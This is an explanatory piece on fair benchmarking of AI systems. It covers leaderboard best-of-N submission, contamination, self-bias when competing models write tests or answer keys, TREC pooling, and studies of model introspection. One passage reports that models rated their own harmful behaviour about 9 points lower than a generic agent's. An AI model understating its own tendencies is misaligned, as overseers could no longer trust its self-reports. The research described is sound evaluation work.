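A developer can tune a system to a hidden test by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a 70% chance of answering any item correctly. On a 500-item test, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

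*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, which found that some companies had tested dozens of private versions and published only the best result. An organiser can limit the number of submissions, publish all of them, or retest the chosen version on reserve items. In the example, retesting would bring the expected score back down to 70%, while making the original test four times longer would only halve the gain from picking the best version.

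### Sharing the training data as well

Systems that take the same test may have trained on different data. If system A outscores system B, its builders may have a better training method or just better data. The difference matters to a researcher choosing a method to copy, though it may not matter to someone choosing a system to use.

| What the competitors share | What a difference in scores reflects |
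|---|---|
| The test | Whole systems, including their training data |
| The test and the training data | Training methods |
| The test and the training method | Training data, or the generators that made it |

The original common task method supplied the training data too, so it compared methods. Some contests, such as the annual WMT contests in machine translation, have had both a constrained track, where teams may train only on data the organisers allow, and an unconstrained track, where they may use anything. A company with a huge private collection of translations could win the unconstrained track with an ordinary method.

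MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that compares computers on AI work. Its training benchmark measures how long a computer takes to train a model to a set level of quality. According to Dell Technologies, one of the entrants, everyone in the Closed division has to use the same data preparation, model, training method and quality target. Any difference in time should then come from the hardware and software. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, the organisation that runs MLPerf, lists a different model or retraining as allowed in the Open division. Small leads mean little even in the Closed division, where MLCommons puts the remaining random variation at very roughly 2.5% either way for image benchmarks and 5% for others.

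MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparisons with results from outside MLPerf and require anyone comparing results from different divisions to say so. For example, in one recent round the chipmaker AMD entered its result for a video-generating model in the Open division, which limits direct comparison with results in the Closed division, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

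Developers of large language models seldom reveal their training data, so sharing it is rarely practical. Only two of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's review described the mixture of training data well enough for someone else to rebuild it, although the two AI readers agreed least on this question. Public rankings of language models therefore compare whole systems. A team that wants to know whether its generator produces better training data than another has to run its own experiment, using the same training method for both and a test that came from neither generator. The restaurant-booking study did this by training a system with each of six simulated users and testing all six systems with real people.

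### A current example: NitiBench+

NitiBench+, a test of Thai law from November 2026, combines most of these choices. Akarajaradwong and colleagues built its 1,670 items from the decisions of three courts. A system reads the facts of a case and gives a verdict, its reasons and the relevant sections of law. Answers are scored from 0 to 10 under Thai bar examiners' marking scheme.

The team divided the items into three parts. The test split has 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law, and the team never publishes them. The validation split has 498 items, chosen the same way, and anyone can download it with the answers. The remaining 672 items are a reserve in case the test split leaks. The team runs every model itself, with the same prompts and search tool, so developers can't keep submitting versions on their own.

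The team can catch models that trained on the public split by comparing their scores on the public and hidden splits. For 13 models with public weights, the two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. The models also ranked almost identically on both splits, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. If a new model scored 6.5 on the public split and 5.5 on the hidden one, the gap would be about six times the largest gap among those 13, and training on the public items would be the most likely explanation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an earlier case where a similar comparison worked. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on GSM1k, a private copy of a public arithmetic test, than on the public test.

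Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The 13 models answered each question three times, but most models on the public ranking answer only once, so chance will produce somewhat larger gaps for them. The check also can't detect an advantage on both splits. The answers are quotations from court decisions, so a model trained on those decisions could score higher on both public and hidden items.

The reserve is less useful than its size suggests, because it can't supply a second test with the same balance of subjects. Securities and finance has only 56 items, and the test split uses at least 29 of them, leaving at most 27 for the other two parts together.

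The organisers also relied on some of the competitors' models. A Claude model extracted the questions and answers from the decisions, although people checked every item against the original. Three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mark the responses, and those companies' newer models take the top seven places. That may reflect ability, but the design can't rule out that the markers favour their own companies' models. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 7.78, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 7.68. That lead is smaller than the largest gap between the two splits, so another set of questions could easily reverse it.

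### A generator that the organiser runs

A fixed test becomes less useful as it is reused, and a test that a system generates for itself may favour that system. As a compromise, an organiser can own the generator, use it to make new items for each round, and give every competitor the same items.

Trashchenkov's engineering benchmark has 41 types of problem, each with one public case and a program that makes new cases by redrawing the numbers, such as the properties of an electrical network. The random choices depend on a *seed*, a starting number that the organiser keeps secret. Anyone can read the program, but they need the seed to reproduce the new cases. The program keeps a new case only if a reference solver can solve it and small changes to the solver's solution don't improve the score.

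In a trial, the program made eight new cases of each type, and all 328 were solvable. For 40 of the 41 types, all eight cases were different. Trashchenkov then gave three agents the public cases and one new case of each type. All three scored slightly higher on the new cases, so there was no sign that they had memorised the public ones. The secret cases should become more useful once models have had time to train on the public set.

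A secret seed hides the new test items, but they still share the structure of the public ones. A developer can run the public program with its own seeds to make as much practice material as it wants. A high score would then support only the claim that the system can solve this generator's problems. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that also generates items from seeds, argues that nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed. That is true of single items, but a system can still learn the patterns in the generator's output. An organiser could reduce this problem by leaving some problem types out of the public program until the round is over.

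An organiser's generator can also produce wrong answers. In one of Trashchenkov's secret cases, all three agents correctly identified which section of a power line had failed, but the checking program marked them wrong because it modelled the fault indicators incorrectly. The benchmark's own checks missed the error because the reference solver used the same faulty code. Trashchenkov now recommends that if every system fails an item in the same way, the item should be treated as a possible mistake in the test. As items get harder, systems fail more often through their own mistakes, so a shared failure becomes weaker evidence of an error in the test.

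Secrecy also has drawbacks. One system's response to a secret case can reveal the answer, so Trashchenkov publishes only total scores, and outsiders can't check the marking of individual items. Each seed also becomes useless once it is public. Different rounds use different items, so comparing systems across rounds requires anchor items or another link between the tests.

### What a shared benchmark costs

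Expert checking makes a shared benchmark expensive to build, and it can also be expensive to run. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $1.74 per NitiBench+ item when it can search the law, or about $870 for the 500 test items, compared with $8,700 for three attempts at all 1,670. Cost was one reason the team ranks models on the smaller set.

The best systems may also soon reach the maximum score. One of Trashchenkov's agents got a perfect score on all 41 new cases and another on 40, so the benchmark can hardly separate them. It can still help someone choose among cheaper models, whose scores varied much more.

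Some answer keys go out of date. In a 2014 case in NitiBench+, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from her social security. The court refused because the law didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applies today's law gives the opposite answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues solve this by dating every question and marking answers under the law in force on that date. In their previous benchmark, which didn't date its questions, 2.3% of the legal citations were out of date after two years.

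A benchmark task can become outdated even if its answers are still correct. In 2025, MLPerf's training benchmark replaced two older models with newer ones because the older ones no longer represented current technology, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). Replacing a task keeps a benchmark relevant, but results on the new task can't be compared with earlier results on the old one.

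A single ranking also won't exactly suit most users. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first overall on NitiBench+ but leads in only nine of the 17 areas of law, so a tax lawyer should look at the tax scores. Price matters too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost about 2.4 cents per item, but DeepSeek scores 6.39 and Haiku 4.62. A firm with thousands of routine questions might reasonably prefer DeepSeek to the overall winner. It could use the shared benchmark to make a shortlist, then test those systems on questions from its own work.

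## How competing systems can still bias a shared benchmark

Giving every system the same questions removes differences in test difficulty, but the test can still favour some competitors. One of them may have written the questions or the reference answers. Competitors' output may also have determined which answers the markers looked at, or which questions stayed in the test. These influences distort scores in different ways, so each needs its own check.

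### When a competitor writes the questions

Because language models now mark so many tests, developers also need tests of how well a model judges. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one such test, built from pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. Both conversations draw on the same document, but one has a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a needless refusal. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the faulty turn and names the type of flaw.

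OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and was also one of the 21 judges. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7, another judge, write a new set using the same instructions and pool of documents.

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the test | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979, so either generator would work for comparing those models with one another. With all 21 judges included, the correlation is still 0.917, high enough to obscure the fact that one judge moved eight places.

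The exact size of the two shifts is uncertain because the new set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the original, which makes the margins of error about two and a half times as wide. On the original set, only 93 rating points separated third place from ninth, so a model that loses a modest advantage can drop several places. GPT-5.5 may also have kept some of its advantage, since Tang and colleagues changed only the generator and GPT-5.5 presumably still checked the conversations that Opus wrote.

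The fairest way to compare either generator with the 19 other judges is to use the set it didn't write. GPT-5.5 then ranks sixth out of 20, and Opus ranks tenth. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus requires a set written by a third generator, because each existing set favours one of them.

A third generator would also help explain why Opus did poorly on the original set. Tang and colleagues tried four changes to Opus's instructions. None raised it to the level of two other Claude models, so they concluded that Opus lacked the ability. But Opus came third on the set it generated itself. Self-bias may explain that result, or something about GPT-5.5's writing may have made the original set unusually hard for Opus.

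Regenerating a test with a second model is an easy check. Tang and colleagues needed only 150 new pairs, before filtering, to reveal the problem. Ideally, the second model comes from a company with no model in the competition.

### When competitors supply the reference answers

Marking can favour the models that supplied the reference answers, even if a neutral author writes the questions. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 questions in Khmer, Cambodia's official language, such as why Tonle Sap Lake changes size between the dry and rainy seasons. A native speaker wrote the questions, and a program marks the responses because AI judges may be unreliable in Khmer.

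The program checks each response for required keywords and compares its short strings of characters with those in a pool of 18,274 reference answers. Nine models, each from a different family, wrote the reference answers, and all nine are also on the leaderboard. There are many correct ways to explain the lake's changes, but a model that wrote some of the reference answers will tend to phrase its explanation the same way it did before, so more of its strings will match.

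To measure this advantage, Loem and colleagues made smaller pools with ten answers per question from each of four families, and replaced one family's answers with those of a fifth. The score of the model that wrote the removed answers fell by about 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to roughly 1. Replacing a different family's answers changed that model's score by less than 0.01, so the drop came from removing its own answers.

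A shift of that size matters most among the leading models. A native speaker ranked responses from four of them without seeing the models' names, and the program's scores put pairs of responses in the same order as the speaker did 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The leaderboard therefore leaves out each model's own reference answers. Keeping them would raise scores by up to 0.04 and change the ranks of eight of the 19 models, mostly by lifting models that wrote reference answers above models that didn't.

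However, the leaderboard keeps answers by other models in the same family. In the replacement experiment, models that had written no reference answers also lost ground when their family's answers were removed, especially GPT, Gemini and Claude models. GPT-6 Sol, for example, may still gain from answers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Loem and colleagues tried the stricter check of leaving out the whole family's answers and found little change in the order, either among the nine models that wrote answers or among the other ten. The stricter rule would matter more for a new model from a tenth family. Without it, that model could be at a disadvantage against the ten models that wrote no answers, because each of them has answers from its own family in the pool.

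### When competitors decide what gets judged

Tests of search engines have a similar problem. Since 1992, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has run contests in which programs search a large collection for documents on set topics. People can't read a million documents for each topic, so the organisers use *pooling*. They combine the top 100 or so documents from each competitor, and people judge only that pool. Every document outside it counts as irrelevant.

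People judge only the documents that the competing systems rank highest, so a later system may find relevant documents that nobody has judged. Suppose a new system returns ten documents and six are relevant. If two of those six were never judged, they count as irrelevant, and the system scores 4 out of 10 instead of 6.

The organisers can estimate this loss by scoring each competitor as if it had not contributed to the answer key. They delete the relevant documents that only that competitor found, then score the competitor again. A stricter version deletes all the relevant documents that only the competitor's team found, because several entries from one team tend to find the same documents.

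*How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) concluded that TREC's comparisons between systems appeared reliable, although the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. In two of the early contests, leaving a competitor out of the pool changed its score by only 0.5% and 2.2% on average.

Pooling worked less well in 2005, on a collection of about a million news stories. Fifty entries each contributed their top 55 documents on each of 50 topics. One entry, from Sabir Research, found 405 relevant documents that no other entry had contributed. Building the pool without this entry cut its score by about a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. No other entry lost more than 12% when it was left out of the pool.

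Most entries relied heavily on the words in each topic's title. In such a large collection, documents containing those words filled the pool and crowded out other relevant ones. Sabir's entry used words from documents that people had judged relevant to the same topics in an earlier collection, so it found documents that the others missed.

Leaving out one competitor at a time can detect such a bias only if at least one competitor doesn't share it. In another 2005 contest, with 25 million web documents, the average loss was a modest 3.9%. But most entries searched only for the title words, so the pool could have missed the same kinds of document however many entries contributed to it. Organisers should therefore also pool results from some unusual systems, even if they are unlikely to win.

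Missing judgments can only lower the score of a system that didn't contribute to the pool. They may be why a newcomer scores below the original competitors, but they can't be why it scores above them.

### When builders keep the items that a model failed

Builders often make a test harder by discarding the items that a strong model gets right. This puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and 100 items defeat both of them. If the builders keep only the 200 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. A may get a few more right on a second attempt, but it still starts well behind. (*SWE-Duel* had the opposite filter, since it kept only bugs that the author's own copy could fix.)

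In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 language models and four tests. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the test items, then discarded the items that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right.

In one of the tests, MNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored 80–90% on the full version. After the test was filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The filtered tests were harder for nearly all the models, but especially for the model used to filter them. Filtering with a model never improved that model's rank and usually lowered it by several places. The ranking of the other models also became unstable,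 partly because the scores were so close together.

People can introduce the same bias when they write questions to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of the ANLI test, they wrote questions to fool the model RoBERTa-large. It scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is weaker than the filtering results because Phang and colleagues had only a few such tests to study.

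Filtering also tends to select items with doubtful answers. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and their agreement averaged 88.5% on the full test but 73.2% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. Some items may be hard because they need careful reasoning, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model's own score to show how hard the test is. Some recent benchmarks filter with a panel of models instead of one, and drop any question that enough of the panel answers correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular to then score the panel's models on the remaining questions. A panel spreads the disadvantage over several models, but a model outside the panel may still look better than it is.

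*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test for Japanese language models, used models from five families to help filter its questions, which may have inflated those families' safety scores. To check for this bias, it compares 15 models from those families with three general-purpose models from outside them. But a difference in scores could also mean that one group is safer than the other. A more informative check would give both groups the questions from before and after filtering, to see whether the gap between them changes. Builders can avoid the problem by filtering with models that won't be tested on the benchmark.

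### When training data comes to resemble the test

A competitor can also benefit without influencing the test, if its training data resembles the published items. Researchers have studied this most closely in programming, where developers train models on many machine-written problems.

In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) compared two popular synthetic training sets with HumanEval and MBPP, two public tests of short Python problems. They found many close matches, especially for HumanEval. When they added one of the training sets to the data for a model from their company, Cohere, the model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but didn't rise on LBPP, a new test of 161 problems that they had commissioned.

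Matton and colleagues could not tell whether the generator had worked from the public test questions or had written so many problems that it covered most of the short, self-contained ones anyone would think of. LBPP is also harder than the other two tests, which could explain why the model didn't improve on it.

LBPP could have a bias of its own, because its writers had to produce problems that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve. This should put Cohere's models at a disadvantage, but the results show no clear sign of it. Between HumanEval and LBPP, one Cohere model rose two places in the ranking and the other three fell by one or two.

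In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how common such matches can be. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for *semantic duplicates*, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the earlier data, then had another AI model judge the closest candidates.

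Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Olmo's developers had filtered their data, but standard filters mostly detect shared wording. None of the filtering methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in a test, then scored it on the other half and on a related test. The ranges below cover different ways of rewording the items.

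| Test | Score before | Held-out half, after | Related test, before | Related test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1% | 49.3–50.7% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form, but it did not improve on a related test of detective puzzles. It had apparently learned to do well on MuSR rather than to reason better in general. The evidence is limited because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. On MBPP, the gain extended to HumanEval, which looks more like real learning. On ZebraLogic, the reworded items didn't help and sometimes hurt.

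Those experiments used high concentrations of duplicates. In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 reworded MuSR items into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on the mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half than copies trained without the duplicates. They based the number of duplicates per item on their estimate for MBPP because they had found none for MuSR in Olmo's data. The result therefore shows what could happen to a heavily duplicated benchmark rather than a typical one.

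Comparing public and hidden scores, as NitiBench+ does, could miss this kind of gain, because it also appears on held-out items from the same benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting scores on a second test of the same subject, one on which the model scores well above chance. If a system improves on the benchmark but not on the second test, the improvement is probably specific to the benchmark.

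Other recent work shows how hard it is to rule out overlap:

- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes programming problems that language models generated from prompts as short as "Write a function". Many were duplicates of one another. The developers removed any whose similarity in meaning to a test item exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding this data and a related set still raised scores on HumanEval and MBPP by 1 to 2 points, which may be real learning.
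- *ReMaRL* (2026) reports a near-duplicate of a HumanEval problem in KodCode, a set of programming problems for training. As a precaution, its developers set aside 156 problems, including some that were probably harmless.
- *X-Coder* (2026) reports very little shared wording between its synthetic problems and LiveCodeBench, another programming test, and concludes that there are no near-duplicates. The highest similarity in meaning was just under 0.88.

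The *X-Coder* result is encouraging but not conclusive. In Olmo's data, 60–85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but similarity scores from different models aren't directly comparable. Someone would have to read *X-Coder*'s closest pairs to be sure.

### Finding items that favour one model family

Organisers don't always know whether a competitor influenced a test, or how. They can still check the items for differential item functioning between model families. The method in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* extends the Rasch model with a term for each model family:

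chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability + easiness + family effect))

The ability term combines many skills, weighted by how much the item depends on each. Otherwise, a law question would seem to favour any family that knows more law. The family effects for each item average zero. If ability and easiness add up to zero, a model with a family effect of +0.5 has a 62% chance of answering correctly, and one with an effect of −0.5 has a 38% chance. The method measures favouritism by the gap between the most and least favoured families, which is 1 in this example.

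The paper applied this to five benchmarks and five families of open models. It rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest gaps, then looked at pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other. For comparison, it also rescored the models on random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The table shows how many of these pairs changed order.

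| Benchmark | Items with the least favouritism | Random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the items with the most favouritism changed the order of closely scored pairs of models far more often than removing random items did. Family differences explain only part of this, because close pairs from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than when random items were removed. Among all pairs from different families, whatever the gap in their scores, only 2.5–4.2% changed order. A lead of less than one point is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but the broad ranking is fairly reliable. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

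An item that favours one model family may still be fair, because the family may have a real skill that the ability term missed. Deleting the item would then remove part of what the test is meant to measure. The family effects were partly consistent between two separate groups of developers, so they weren't just noise. But two language models compared strongly affected items with similar unaffected ones and found no reliable difference in content that would explain these effects.

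Another limitation is that the method estimates ability from the same items it checks. If a competitor wrote the whole test and every item favoured its own model family equally, the method would count the advantage as higher ability and flag nothing. Organisers in the position of Tang and colleagues would therefore still have to regenerate the test with another model. They would also have too few systems to use the method, which used answers from at least 1,823 models for each benchmark.

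## When each system must be tested on its own behaviour

A benchmark that tests systems on their own behaviour needs a separate answer key for each system, even if every system gets the same prompts. Suppose an evaluator asks two systems to continue a list of animals, and System A adds "cat" while System B adds "bear". In a new conversation, the evaluator asks each system what the second letter of its reply to that list would be. The right answer is "a" for System A and "e" for System B, so grading System B with System A's key would count a correct prediction as wrong.

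Tests of error detection also need a separate answer key for each system, because two systems that answer the same questions will get different ones wrong. Using the same prompts for every system stops builders from choosing convenient ones, but it doesn't make the scores comparable, because some systems' behaviour is easier to predict. For example, if a system adds "cat" to every list, it can score 100% at predicting the second letter of the word it will add by always answering "a".

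### Training models to predict themselves

Much of the research on this question responds to *Looking Inward* (October 2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether language models can *introspect*. They defined this as a model knowing facts about itself that nobody could work out from its training data. They asked each model about a property of the reply it would give to a prompt, such as the reply's second letter or whether it would be an even number. They asked about a property rather than the whole reply because a model could have given the whole reply by ignoring the hypothetical and simply answering the prompt. The models had to answer without writing out any working.

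Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on six held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. These datasets used the same kinds of question as the training data, but their prompts came from different sources. For example, a model might be trained on sentences from Wikipedia and tested on lists of animals.

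The improvement could have come from patterns in the records that another model could also learn. To check this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The table shows how accurately two of the models predicted themselves and each other.

| Predictor | Llama's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
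| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The arithmetic is the same as when two systems swap tests, but here the researchers want to measure the advantage each system has on its own behaviour. The two advantages sum to 48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6 = 29.5 points, an average of about 15 each. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

Greater general ability can't explain the result, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The information in the records can't explain it alone either, since both models had it. A shortage of examples is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

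In a second test, the researchers changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On held-out prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had only memorised its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

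When predicting properties of their own long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, models couldn't beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a user could sway their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

### What the second model leaves open

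GPT-4o differs from Llama, and training on 30,000 records may not remove that difference. Llama might therefore predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does, as a closely related model would, without any special access to its own workings.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this idea with 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers took pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured the probability each model gave to each sentence. They then asked the models which sentence was better. If a model can introspect, its answers should track its own probabilities better than they track a near-twin's. The researchers found that the more alike two models were, the better one's answers tracked the other's probabilities,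 and that pairing a model with itself gave no extra advantage. Song and colleagues used a different task and didn't train the models to predict themselves, so similarity is a plausible but unproven explanation of the 2024 result.

Related models can share a model's advantage in explaining itself, even after training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what certain internal signals in Llama 3.1 8B respond to, such as the names of cities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3 8B, from another company, scored 70.3, but the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 at first, and 74.1 with a better converter between the two models' internal formats. Li, Guo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has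 information about itself that outsiders lack. In this task, though, much of the advantage seems to come from being able to read the signals.

A self-advantage also doesn't show how a model makes its predictions. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its reply internally and then read off the second letter. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this would be privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to monitor its own states.

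They also found that a program with no access to the model could pass some tests equally well. In one test, Llama 3 70B had to predict how strongly its internal states favoured a known fact when the prompt contradicted that fact. It chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only two names from the question, such as France and Rome, was right 50% of the time.

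### How the 2026 studies revise the picture

Some newer studies support a self-advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models the same prompts, asked them to predict their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of a reply, and checked the predictions against what each model did. Without special training, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. However, the other models had no records of that behaviour to learn from, and the comparison didn't adjust for similarity between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those other models were stronger.

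*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the second-model control to more natural behaviour and found that the advantage disappeared. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

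In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own broader tendencies, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They showed the models the exact test items from nine evaluations and compared the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour.

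| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answers about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. It also introduced a bias, since models estimated their own harmful behaviour at about 9 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out a small one.

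These averages include some evaluations where there was little self-knowledge to detect. Models mostly found the same academic subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation there was specific to one model. But self-prediction was also poor on tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, where that share was as high as 97%.

The 2024 test with changed behaviour also needs a more careful reading, because training a model on records of its behaviour can change that behaviour and make the records out of date. Blandfort and Pawar found that their trained models partly described what they had been like before training.

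Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found conditions in which a model's self-descriptions do keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using answers recorded before the training. At the same time, they trained it to keep its ordinary behaviour close to the original. Where its old and new behaviour still differed, its explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. On a harder test about refusing requests, the figure was 63%. Without the training to keep its behaviour stable, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

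*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results on privileged access as mixed. The evidence for such access is strongest for simple features of a single short reply and weakest for general tendencies. A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore poor evidence of what it would do.

### Why raw scores mislead

A similar question is whether a system, or a separate detector, can identify the system's wrong answers. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each of two systems.

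| | System wrong 40% of the time | System wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 320 of 400 | 40 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 60 of 600 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 30% |
| Detector's accuracy | 86% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "right" | 60% | 95% |

The detector separates right from wrong answers equally well for both systems. Only the *base rate*, the share of answers that are wrong, has changed. Because it is lower for the second system, most of the detector's flags there are false alarms, while most of its flags for the first system are correct. Its accuracy is higher on the second system, but still lower than if it never flagged anything.

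Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the 80% and the 10% separately. If the detector gives each answer a risk score, they can instead use *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector above scores 0.85 on both systems. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting invented or unsupported statements, uses AUROC as its main measure.

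One of the main results on self-knowledge comes from *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which MMLU questions Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time. The paper concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored as well as either model, and these two accuracies alone are weak evidence for that conclusion.

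The AUROC results are more informative. A small model trained on Gemma 3 27B's record predicted its right and wrong answers with 79.6% accuracy, barely above the 78.8% from always guessing "right". But its AUROC was 0.811, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Training the same small model on the records of eight systems raised this to 0.865, which suggests that much of the skill is recognising what is difficult for language models in general.

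Real self-knowledge can also be hard to detect when models find the same questions difficult. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's errors from either its own internal representation of a question or another model's. The other model's representation usually worked about as well. But the two models succeeded or failed together on 75–80% of questions, so signs of trouble in one also predicted errors in the other. On questions that only one of them got right, the model's own representation had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The advantage is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because in this selected set the other model's success always meant that the first model had failed, which made the other model's representation a misleading guide.

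#### Calibration

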